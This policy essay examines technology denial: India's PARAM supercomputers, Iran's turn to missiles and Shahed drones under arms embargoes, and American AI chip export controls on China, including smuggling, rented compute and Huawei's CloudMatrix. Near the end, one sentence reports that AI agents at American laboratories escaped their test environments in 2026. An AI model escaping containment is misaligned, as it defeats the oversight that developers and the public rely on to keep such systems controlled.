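Denial probably explains the timing of India's national supercomputer project, since delays over the Cray it wanted for weather forecasting were a main motive. It explains much less about the design. Patnaik thought parallel processing was the only way to build the next generation of supercomputers, and says the 1990 PARAM prototype was comparable to European machines. European researchers could buy Crays and were building parallel computers anyway. Denial also explains little about the later clusters. Clemson University faced no embargo and built a cluster because ordinary computers had become cheap and powerful. India would very likely have had parallel computers and clusters by 2000 even if Washington had approved every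 sale.

PARAM worked well enough for research and image processing, though the nuclear centre's interest in a Cray suggests that Indian parallel machines did not meet every need. There is no good evidence that PARAM contributed to the 1998 nuclear tests. According to a US Energy Department study that GAO describes, personal computers are adequate for the simple weapons that a new nuclear state can make, and fast computers would be more useful to India after the tests, when it had data to put into them.

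The United States could easily see PARAM but had difficulty restraining it. At the weather centre, an American-appointed gatekeeper controlled access to the Cray and checked what it was processing, while Indian officials alone decided who used PARAM. The American government could have tried to block the chips, but by then they were commercial products with many other buyers. It also had more influence over finished machines than over chips after a sale. In 1997 a computer made by the American company Sun Microsystems was found at a Chinese military research institute without a licence, and was back in the United States by November. With a cluster of ordinary computers, American officials would have had no single licensed machine to trace or demand back.

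## Iran's missiles and drones under arms embargoes

Iran lost its American supplier of aircraft after the 1979 revolution and came to depend on a different class of weapon, much as India built a different kind of computer when the United States would not sell it the one it wanted. Iran built up ballistic missiles from the 1980s and cheap attack drones from the 2010s, while its air force kept flying fighters from the 1970s. The embargoes explain the turn to missiles fairly well, but the turn to drones much less well. The 2026 war also showed that neither weapon could do everything a modern air force does.

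### An air force without its supplier

By the mid-1970s Iran's ruler, Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, was the largest customer for American military equipment. According to USIP's *Iran's Missiles*, Iran had more than 400 combat aircraft and the largest air force in the Gulf. But it relied on foreign technicians and parts to run that force. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (2019) says that after the revolution Iran lost tens of thousands of these technicians and its deliveries of American and British spare parts. The F-16 and F-18 fighters the shah had ordered never arrived. The regular armed forces also lost roughly 40 to 60 per cent of their manpower to the new government's purges and to desertions.

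Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. Its air superiority soon prevented Iran from striking targets more than 150 kilometres away, according to NTI's *Iran Missile Overview*. In October 1982 Iraq also began firing Soviet-made Scud ballistic missiles, and Iran looked for missiles of its own. Libya delivered the first eight Scuds in December 1984, and Iran fired one at an oil installation near Kirkuk the following March. Iran Watch's *Iran's Missile Milestones* puts Iran's wartime total at 121, far fewer than Iraq fired.

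When its Libyan missiles ran low, Iran offered to help finance North Korea's missile programme in return for technology and an option to buy the resulting missiles (Iran Watch's *Iran's Missile Program*). The US State Department estimated that by 1982 North Korea was already supplying more than 40 per cent of Iran's $2 billion in annual arms imports. The Iran Brief describes this trade as an unexpected side effect of the American embargo.

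In the spring of 1983 the United States launched Operation Staunch, sending diplomats to allied capitals to persuade governments to stop selling arms to Iran. The Reagan administration then undercut the campaign by secretly selling Iran weapons in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon, as *Arms for Hostages (1985-1986)* (2025) recounts.

After the war Iran learned to make missiles at home, at first with North Korean parts and designs. By 2019 it had the largest missile force in the Middle East, including missiles with ranges of up to 2,000 kilometres. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency, Iran used missiles to threaten distant enemies and deter them from attacking because it lacked a modern air force.

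### From model aircraft to the Shahed-136

Drones took much longer to become important. IISS's *Uninhabited Middle East* (2026) traces them to the war with Iraq, when Iran could not get enough reconnaissance from its crewed fighters. Universities, soldiers and volunteers fitted cameras to radio-controlled model aircraft. For about twenty years afterwards, drones received much less money and political support than missiles.

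This changed in the late 2000s. Iran's missiles were becoming accurate enough to need better information about their targets, and commanders in the Revolutionary Guards, the force that runs the missile programme, wanted drones for combat. Iranian engineers copied several foreign drones, some of which had crashed in Iran. The best-known result is the Shahed-136, which flies into its target and explodes. It is an enlarged version of Iran's copy of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon.

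Outside estimates usually put the cost of a Shahed-136 at $20,000 to $50,000. By comparison, IISS lists a reusable armed drone from the United Arab Emirates at $499,000 and says rivals to another Emirati model sell for $3.5–5 million.

Iran has supplied missiles or drones to armed groups in Lebanon, Iraq and Yemen. The Houthi movement in Yemen has fired Iranian missiles at targets more than 900 kilometres away, mostly the Saudi capital. Russia received its first Shahed drones in August 2022 and used them against Ukraine within a month, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. Iran then gave Russia the knowledge to build its own. The Russian plant at Alabuga aimed to supply 6,000 drones by September 2025, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*. The institute estimates that the plant made at least 4,700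 in the first eight months of 2024. Iran has also sold Russia hundreds of close-range ballistic missiles, according to Iran Watch.

### Why the parts are hard to control

Only a few countries make modern fighters, their governments approve each sale, and the buyer needs spare parts and expert help for decades. A supplier can therefore do great harm by withdrawing its support, as the United States did to Iran in 1979. A Shahed drone flies only once, so it doesn't need decades of support, and its electronics come largely from the civilian market.

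The Missile Technology Control Regime, an international agreement, covers complete drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more. The Shahed-136 reportedly flies up to 2,000 kilometres. But Iran did not need to import complete drones, and many of the parts inside them required no export licence when their makers sold them. Hayes (2025), in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, reports that investigators found a European manufacturer's part in a North Korean missile. The manufacturer explained that the part had many civilian uses and no serial number, and that it sold the part through several distributors and could not follow later sales, including those online.

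Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that examines recovered weapons, studied nearly 2,000 components from 20 drones of the Shahed-136 type, some Iranian and some Russian-built. It could identify the brand of just over 1,400 components, and all but 15 of these carried the brands of companies outside Iran and Russia. One Shahed that Ukraine recovered in April 2023 contained a part made that January.

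Estimates of the American share of parts in Iranian drones differ widely. Ukrainian intelligence attributed 40 of 52 parts from one drone, or 77 per cent, to American companies, according to a CNN report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *Single Iranian attack drone found to contain parts*. StateWatch's *Iranian Shaheds* (2025) uses Conflict Armament Research's data to report a fall from 82 per cent in 2022 to 57 per cent in 2024, while Hayes gives 48 per cent for Iranian drones as a group. The samples differ, and some counts may include parts with no readable brand. Chips with an American brand may also have been made elsewhere, and some of the parts are counterfeit. But all the counts show that the drones still depended on foreign electronics despite sanctions.

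In one Russian Kh-69 cruise missile from 2024, Russian companies had made 29 per cent of the parts dated 2021 but 90 per cent of those dated 2023. Controls may have pushed the missile's makers towards domestic parts, while drone makers could still evade the same controls and buy abroad, but the evidence is thin because it comes from a single missile.

The G7 and the European Union have since improved their list of goods that exporters should watch. The February 2024 version covers more than 90 per cent of the parts in a sample of recovered drones and missiles. Enforcement remains difficult because much of the trade has moved to countries that do not apply the sanctions. Kasapoğlu, in *Between Attrition and Adaptation*, estimates that China supplies more than 60 per cent of the electronics in Shahed drones, though many of these originate in the United States, Europe or Japan. Conflict Armament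 Research traced hundreds of supply chains and found that many led back to a handful of large distributors, which may still be useful points of control.

### Whether the embargoes caused the change

Iran passes the first test because it clearly wanted aircraft. It bought American weapons from a government it regarded as an enemy, and it bought Soviet fighters as soon as it could.

For the second test, it helps that the restrictions varied over time.

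| Period | Restrictions on arms sales to Iran | What Iran acquired |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1988 | American embargo, with a worldwide campaign from 1983 | Scuds from Libya and North Korea; Chinese fighters from 1987 |
| 1989–2010 | American sanctions, but no general UN embargo | Soviet MiG-29s and Su-24s; Iraqi aircraft flown to Iran in 1991; North Korean missile technology |
| 2010–2020 | UN ban on most major weapons | Russian air-defence missiles in 2016; home-made missiles and drones |
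| 2020–2025 | UN ban lapsed, American sanctions continued | No renewal of the fighter fleet |

In 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected Iran to buy advanced fighters, probably from Russia, once the UN embargo ended. In March 2026, with a UN embargo in force again, IISS reported that Iran had not updated its fighter fleet in decades and had neglected traditional air operations in favour of missiles and attack drones. By then, Iran probably relied on missiles and drones by choice as well as necessity. But the years without a UN embargo do not show what Iran would have done in an open market, because American sanctions still left it short of money.

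Iran would probably have had some missiles even without the revolution or the embargo, since the shah was already seeking them, as well as aircraft, before 1979. He asked Washington for its Lance missile and, when it refused, paid Israel to develop a missile with him in a scheme called Project Flower. Bahgat (2024) adds that Iran was testing a short-range rocket in the mid-1970s. After 1979 Iran relied on missiles to strike distant targets, a job the shah had given to his air force.

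The embargo was a major cause of that shift, but not the only one. The purges removed experienced officers, and the new rulers distrusted the regular armed forces, including the air force. Iraq's missile attacks gave Iran a reason to want missiles of its own. American bases, Gulf oil installations and Israel all lie within 2,000 kilometres of Iran, which also favoured missiles. Even a well-equipped Iranian air force would have had little chance against the American one, so missiles might have looked like better value anyway. Still, Iran turned to Scuds when it needed to bomb distant targets and no longer could, and the loss of American parts and technicians was a major reason why it could not.

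The case that the embargo pushed Iran towards drones is weaker. Israel had been developing them since the 1970s under no comparable embargo, and Iran's most famous drone descends from an Israeli model. Drones evidently attract even states with good aircraft. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have adopted them in large numbers although they can buy modern fighters, and the United States, with the world's strongest air force, has a programme called LUCAS that tries to match Russia's success with the Shahed. The embargo may explain why Iran specialised in one-way attack drones so early, but they remained marginal during the embargo's first three decades.

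Export limits also led the Gulf states to get drones from other suppliers. They had wanted large American drones, but for years Washington limited exports because of the Missile Technology Control Regime. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bought Chinese drones instead, then turned to South Africa, Turkey and their own industries.

### What denial achieved

The embargoes kept Iran's air force weak. In 2019 its most capable aircraft were American models from the 1960s and 1970s, and Iran was the only country still flying the F-14. Ahmad writes in *Iran’s ‘Forward Defense’ Doctrine Missile and Space Programs* that the air force used half of its F-14s for spare parts. An American defence official says in *Russia, China Expected to Equip Iran With Fighters and Tanks* (2019) that sanctions and the UN embargo had constrained Iran's ambition to dominate the region.

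This mattered when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* (Boot, 2026) reports that their forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in the first month and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Because Iran could not defend its airspace, its mobile missile launchers were exposed. Kasapoğlu reports that some American aircraft followed launchers back to their storage sites and destroyed them. The shortage of launchers then limited how fast Iran could fire, even while it had plenty of missiles.

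Missiles and drones had replaced Iran's bombers but not the fighters that would have protected them. An analyst quoted by WBTO-FM in March 2026 played down the damage to the air force, saying that Iran "was never built on an air force". That describes the Islamic Republic's strategy fairly, but it leaves out how much the lack of one hurt Iran in this war.

### How the substitutes performed in war

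On the third test, the results depend on what Iran wanted its missiles and drones to do. They were meant to deter attack, but they failed to prevent the war of June 2025 or the larger one in 2026. They were also inefficient at reaching targets. In June 2025, fewer than 50 of more than 570 ballistic missiles hit military bases, populated areas or important infrastructure. In the 2026 fighting, by Kasapoğlu's figures, nearly 170 of more than 2,000 got through. The success rate was about 8 or 9 per cent in both wars.

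Even so, the missiles and drones that got through did serious damage. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reports hits on radars, satellite communications and aircraft at American bases in five countries. Those that defenders shot down used up scarce interceptors. During the 12-day war in 2025, American forces fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors, about a quarter of their stock. A Patriot interceptor costs roughly $4 million, 80 to 200 times as much as a Shahed, though defenders also have cheaper ways to stop drones. In July 2026, *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) described Pentagon warnings about dwindling supplies of THAAD and Patriot interceptors.

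By the tenth day of the 2026 war, American officials estimated that Iran's drone launches had fallen by 83 per cent and its missile launches by about 90 per cent. Kasapoğlu warns against reading these figures as the share of weapons destroyed, since Iran may have been saving or moving some of them. Iran still fired missiles at American bases in Jordan on 30 August.

Shuker and Milburn (2026) go further in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, writing that by mid-July Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace". The renewed fighting in August makes that look premature. Iran's bargaining power also came from its position on the Strait of Hormuz, where it can use mines and small boats to threaten shipments of much of the world's oil. The missiles and drones made the war expensive for Iran's enemies and kept Iran fighting, but they could not protect the country.

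### Visible weapons with many suppliers

On the fourth test, the results differ for seeing the weapons and for restraining them. Foreign governments know a great deal about Iran's arsenal. Iran parades its missiles and broadcasts their launches, and investigators have examined its drones part by part using wreckage from Ukraine. Governments know less about numbers and locations, because Iran stores many missiles underground and scatters its drones. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that Iran might still have 70 per cent of its pre-war missile stockpile. Two days later the American commander in the region told senators that his forces had hit 90 per cent of Iran's defence industry. Both figures could be right, since one concerns missiles and the other factories, but they leave Iran's remaining strength very uncertain.

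Outsiders now find it harder to restrain Iran's arms production, especially of drones. The United States could cripple the shah's air force by withholding parts and technicians. Outsiders still have some influence over missile production, because solid-fuel missiles require specialised machinery and imported chemicals, and Iran's enemies have bombed the factories and intercepted some shipments. Drone production is harder to disrupt because it is spread over many workshops and suppliers, and the parts are often interchangeable. Kasapoğlu expects Iran to rebuild its drone force within months and its missile force more slowly.

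Iran has also lost some control over its own technology. The Houthis make simpler drones themselves, and Russia has put Chinese jet engines into some of its versions of the Shahed. Even if Iran stopped supplying them, both would keep what they have learned.

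## China's AI chips under American export controls

Sanctions did little to keep ordinary electronics out of Iranian drones. The most advanced AI chips are easier to withhold, because one American company, Nvidia, designs most of them and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. China now has much less computing power than the United States. Chinese companies have responded to the controls by smuggling chips, renting chips located abroad and buying Chinese ones.

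### The refused Intel processors and Sunway TaihuLight

In early 2015 the world's fastest supercomputer was Tianhe-2, at a state computing centre in Guangzhou. Its operators planned to roughly double its speed with new Intel processors. The US Commerce Department refused Intel an export licence because it believed China used the Tianhe computers for nuclear weapons research. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers. It had 40,960 Chinese-designed processors and ran the ranking's test at 93 petaflops (93 million billion calculations per second), nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2.

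The refusal may have strengthened official support for Chinese processors, but it did not start the work that led to TaihuLight, which people often cite as proof that the refusal backfired. Chinese engineers could hardly have designed the processor and built the machine in the 14 months after the refusal, and a supercomputer in Jinan had used an earlier processor of the same family in 2011. The refusal's effect is easier to trace in Tianhe-2, whose engineers replaced the missing Intel parts with a Chinese accelerator and finished the upgrade at least two years late.

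TaihuLight was also less capable than its ranking suggests. The Top500 test mostly measures arithmetic speed. On another test, which depends more on moving data to and from memory, TaihuLight was slower than the older Tianhe-2. TaihuLight's memory could not supply data fast enough to keep its processors busy, and China's AI chips have a similar weakness.

### Huawei after 2019

In May 2019 the United States put the telecommunications company Huawei on its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying listed companies without a licence. A year later it extended the ban to foreign factories that use American tools, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips in September 2020. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021.

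Huawei then rebuilt much of its supply chain in China. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, its Pura 70 phones contain 33 Chinese components and only 5 foreign ones, and SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, makes their processors. This count can overstate Huawei's independence, though, because SMIC's factories still depended on foreign tools.

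Huawei had designed its first Ascend AI chip before it lost access to TSMC's factories, so the cut-off changed who made its chips more than what it designed. Later controls also changed who bought them, because few Chinese developers had reason to struggle with an unfamiliar alternative while they could get Nvidia's best chips.

### The rules on AI chips

The controls of October 2022 covered both AI chips and the tools for making them. Washington has revised them repeatedly.

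| Date | American measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest AI chips and for advanced chipmaking tools | Nvidia sold China versions with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, which also cover Chinese-owned firms abroad | Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more tools | Chinese firms relied on stockpiles and began developing their own memory |
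| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Washington let sales resume in July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the faster H200 | Nvidia had stopped shipping it by November |
| May 2026 | Guidance that Chinese-owned firms abroad still need licences | Officials had left this unclear for a year |
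| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent many chips to Chinese firms | Chinese firms warned of delays |

The H20 calculated slowly but had fast memory, which made it useful for running trained models. Blablová and Rahman (2025) recount in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump personally and warned that the company would lose $5.5 billion. Washington relented, and in August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from the chip. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying it.

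The H200 is much stronger and, by IFP's calculation, exceeds the performance thresholds almost tenfold. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow its sale to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* attributes the decision partly to a fear that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. The rule that followed required exporters to show that there was enough supply for American customers, have the chips tested in the United States, and guard against misuse through remote access, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

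The gap in export controls for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries was apparently an accident. Quartz (2026) reports that it opened when the administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, and that companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia may have used it to buy Nvidia's newest chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the 2023 licence requirement had remained in force throughout.

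These reversals made both of the main American aims harder to achieve. Chips that China bought while the rules were relaxed stayed in its data centres after they tightened. A Chinese company whose supply had been cut off, restored and cut off again had good reason to find a domestic supplier.

### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could legally rent one in a foreign data centre. A new rule requires a licence for chips that will go into a data centre providing Chinese companies with "significant" computing power. The Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed work on the rule (BIS 2026).

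The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a rating of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. That is very few for training leading models, since developers now use hundreds of thousands of chips.

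Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the limit also applies to the total across "linked" data centres, which share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing its chips among connected buildings. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on.

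The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Megaspeed's history shows how little a company needed to pass as a foreign buyer. Three weeks after Washington blocked sales to Chinese-owned firms everywhere, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singapore company. Four days later, in November 2023, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), which cites The New York Times. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then secured a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips without a licence. Huang told senators in December 2026 that he had not known at the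 time that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, but he did not say how many it had received.

Estimates of the total trade in restricted chips are uncertain. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. A recent Nvidia system draws about 2 kilowatts per chip, so this would be roughly 750,000 chips, or more if many were older models that draw less power. Nanos, Patel and Sherman work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on this market, and much of their evidence is private.

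The public part of Nanos and colleagues' evidence comes from customs records. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. That gap alone is weak evidence of smuggling, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where they went next, so a legal server shipped through Malaysia would produce the same mismatch. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary office equipment. Nanos and colleagues value the suspicious trade at about $11 billion in 2026. If a typical AI server costs $400,000 and holds eight chips, that would buy about 220,000 chips.

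The rules still allow sales of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States, and McGuire thinks Megaspeed may have received chips from one such firm after Nvidia put it on an internal "do not sell" list. Nanos and colleagues add that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

Many Chinese developers therefore responded to the controls by finding other ways to use Nvidia chips, which left them exposed to the next American rule. Renting was especially easy to restrict because the chips were in countries where the United States had influence. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) cites an IFP estimate, made before the new rule, that chips rented abroad could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

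### Many weaker chips in one machine

On the technical side, Huawei compensates for its weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips so closely that they can work on a large model almost as one machine. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 does the same with 72 chips. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

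| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
| Computing speed | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 1.7 times |
| High-bandwidth memory | 49.2 terabytes | 13.8 terabytes | 3.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 terabytes per second | 576 terabytes per second | 2.1 times |
| Power | 559 kilowatts | 145 kilowatts | 3.9 times |

Much of the CloudMatrix 384's performance depends on the connections between its chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) says Huawei puts eight Ascend chips, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips in each unit. The switches pass data between the chips in a unit and connect to a second layer of switches, which joins all 48 units. A separate network links one CloudMatrix to another. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that the machine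 uses optical links throughout, with 14 transceivers (devices that convert electrical signals to light and back) for each chip.

CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much power per calculation as Nvidia's system, or 2.6 times by Patel and colleagues' estimate. China can afford the extra electricity. An Nvidia installation with the same 300 petaflops would draw about 242 kilowatts, 317 less than CloudMatrix. In constant use, that difference comes to about 2.8 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $220,000 at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is small for a system that costs millions of dollars.

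The number of chips required is a more serious problem. Huawei needs about 3.2 of its chips to match one of Nvidia's, so making up for low speed by connecting more of them uses up its limited supply faster. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes (its term for these large linked systems) based on the 910C. If each held 384 chips, they would equal about 120,000 of the chips in Nvidia's GB200 system. That is substantial computing power, but a single large American developer can have more.

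Huawei's CloudMatrix is a substitute for Nvidia's systems, not a different approach to AI. Nvidia also links more chips with each generation, and Huawei would have had reason to do the same without export controls. The controls probably led Huawei to link so many chips so soon, even though the system uses more power than Nvidia's customers would accept.

### Chipmaking tools and memory

Huawei can get only a limited number of chips because SMIC has trouble making them. Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuit patterns on silicon discs called wafers. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. SMIC has to use older machines and print the finest patterns in several passes, which raises costs and makes errors more likely.

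Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips work, compared with about 90 per cent at TSMC. These figures are estimates from mid-2025, and SMIC's yield may have improved since.

Controls on tools are also easier to enforce than controls on chips. CSIS points out that chipmaking machines are heavy, sold in small numbers and hard to install and maintain, while traders can hide chips in ordinary equipment. Even so, Chinese companies spent $38 billion on products and services from major foreign toolmakers in 2024. The MATCH Act, which McGuire expects Congress to pass by the end of 2026, would ban ASML from selling China the most sophisticated of the older machines.

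Huawei's output before 2025 also depended heavily on Taiwan. After the controls began, Huawei used shell companies to get TSMC to make more than two million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Each 910C contains two, so the stock was enough for about a million chips. The thousand supernodes Huawei had deployed by September 2026 would need only about 770,000 dies, so it could have built them all with Taiwanese dies, although SMIC was also making dies by then. TSMC stopped production for the shell companies after it discovered the deception, so Huawei cannot repeat this.

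China is also short of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor with very wide connections to it. When a language model generates text, the processor has to read the model's weights from memory for each new word or part of a word, so slow memory leaves the processor idle. If each step requires reading 80 gigabytes of weights, Nvidia's B200, which can read 8 terabytes per second, has enough bandwidth for about 100 steps per second, while the 910C, which can read 3.2 terabytes per second, has enough for about 40. Operators serve many users at once to make better use of each read, but faster memory still helps. Two South Korean companies and one American company make almost all of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and American rules have restricted its sale to China since December 2024.

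Developers also often complain that Huawei's software crashes and lacks good documentation, and Huawei has had to send engineers to its main customers. In 2025 the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training, because the better Nvidia chips were scarce. Soviet planners similarly reserved good computers for the highest priorities.

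Estimates of how far Huawei trails its American rivals depend on which chips are compared and whether the measure is chip performance or total output. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman found Nvidia's B200 three times as fast as Huawei's 910C. The Council on Foreign Relations put the gap between the two companies' best chips at about fivefold and expected it to reach 17-fold by 2027. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites IFP's estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for American companies. Huawei's output would then be about 1 to 2 per cent of the American total.

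### How large the compute gap is

China's total computing power lags less than Huawei's output does, because Chinese companies can also use imported, smuggled and rented chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) projects the 2027 ratio of all AI compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. The ratio is 6 to 1 if Washington does deals with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent through large American cloud companies. It rises to 12 to 1 if Washington instead strictly enforces limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

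| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement leaves a wider gap in each column, but this comparison assumes that American policy does not affect how fast Chinese production grows. Opponents of the controls believe that it does. If a strict policy would turn slow Chinese growth into fast growth, the choice is between strict enforcement with fast growth and deals with slow growth, and the gap in 2030 is fivefold either way. Strict enforcement would then widen the American lead for a few years, but not in 2030. If Chinese production grows slowly under either policy, strict enforcement leaves a gap more than three times as wide as deals would.

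The evidence so far supports a weaker version of the opponents' claim. Denying China chips increased Chinese spending and gave Huawei customers, but SMIC lacks tools more than it lacks demand. Beijing also wanted self-reliance before 2022 and kept pursuing it when Washington relaxed the rules. A stricter policy would probably speed up Chinese production somewhat, though by less than the difference between Rhodium's two forecasts.

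Chinese companies say that the November rule has hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone in China now had less advanced compute and that training the company's next models would probably take longer. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some plans for data centres abroad. Tencent had little reason to invent delays to its own products when speaking to shareholders, although companies sometimes exaggerate the harm from regulations they dislike. Alibaba also designs AI chips, so it may recover some of its losses by selling them to companies that can no longer rent from abroad.

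On the third test, the Chinese route has worked well enough to train strong models, though usually on Nvidia hardware and sometimes using distillation. It has produced far less computing power than China could have bought.

### What outsiders can no longer see

China used to publicise its supercomputers. In 2019 it had more than 200 of the machines in the Top500, a ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. The United States then put more Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List, and around 2021 China stopped submitting its best machines to the ranking. By then it had built two that could perform about a billion billion calculations per second, and neither was listed. Foreign specialists learned about them mainly from scientific papers, one of which won the field's leading prize in 2021. The timing suggests that Chinese officials gave up the prestige of being ranked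 to avoid further sanctions. American restrictions explain this secrecy better than they explain why China built TaihuLight, an earlier supercomputer.

Owners of AI supercomputers in China have also become more secretive. Publishing the number and type of their chips may expose a smuggler or draw sanctions on a supplier. CSIS reports that Western companies that once sold to Chinese chipmakers can no longer follow the industry as closely.

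American legislators want to track exported chips by requiring the chips to confirm their location. In one method, a computer at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres. The chip is therefore within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in mainland China.

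Location checks would expose a chip that someone had moved from Singapore to Shenzhen. They would not detect a Chinese company renting a chip that stayed in Singapore, and they would not cover Huawei's chips. Older Nvidia chips would need new software, which a smuggler has no reason to install. The checks may also discourage Chinese customers from buying American chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely, which the company denied. As Chinese data centres switch to Huawei, location checks will cover a shrinking share of China's compute.

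Satellites can still find large data centres by their substations and cooling equipment, and Huawei's power-hungry systems make these sites larger. But satellite photographs don't show who is using the chips or what model they are training. A foreign cloud company knows who its customers are and can refuse to serve them, much as the American gatekeeper at India's weather centre controlled access to the Cray. The November rule restricts Chinese computing power now but gives up some of that information. Chinese developers who move their work from rented chips in Malaysia to domestic data centres also come more fully under the Chinese government's control.

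### Whether to sell

The best American policy now depends partly on how AI will develop. AI models already help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Some people expect it to accelerate so sharply that whoever leads then will gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, a few years of superior computing power may outweigh almost any later disadvantage. If progress is more gradual, it matters more which country's chips the world uses in the 2030s. Rhodium places Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, and many supporters of controls among those who expect sharp acceleration, and Huang among those who expect gradual progress.

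Huang and his allies argue that tighter controls would speed up China's progress towards self-reliance, while sales would keep it dependent on American computing. The French spinning case gives them some support. The equivalent policy would be for Washington to sell chips but withhold the tools for making them, as Britain sold yarn but withheld spinning machines. But Nvidia's chips can train the models that Washington worries about, whereas British yarn could not help France build a strategic technology. And while the French mill owners bought whatever was cheapest, Beijing has told companies to avoid some American chips even when they were for sale.

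Supporters of strict controls have recently added a safety argument. After AI agents at American laboratories escaped from their test environments in 2026, several industry leaders called for slower development at the frontier. Anthropic argues that the United States can slow down only if China does too, which chip controls could bring about. Parrack thinks the American lead in compute is already large enough to allow a slowdown. One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore use part of its compute for safety and security work and still keep pace with the Chinese laboratory.

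That estimate is rough because it assumes research speed rises with about the square root of compute. Parrack also considers the possibility of China pooling its compute while American companies compete with one another. Stolen weights or distillation could erase much of a lead in models without new chips, so Parrack wants laboratories to use the extra time to improve their security.

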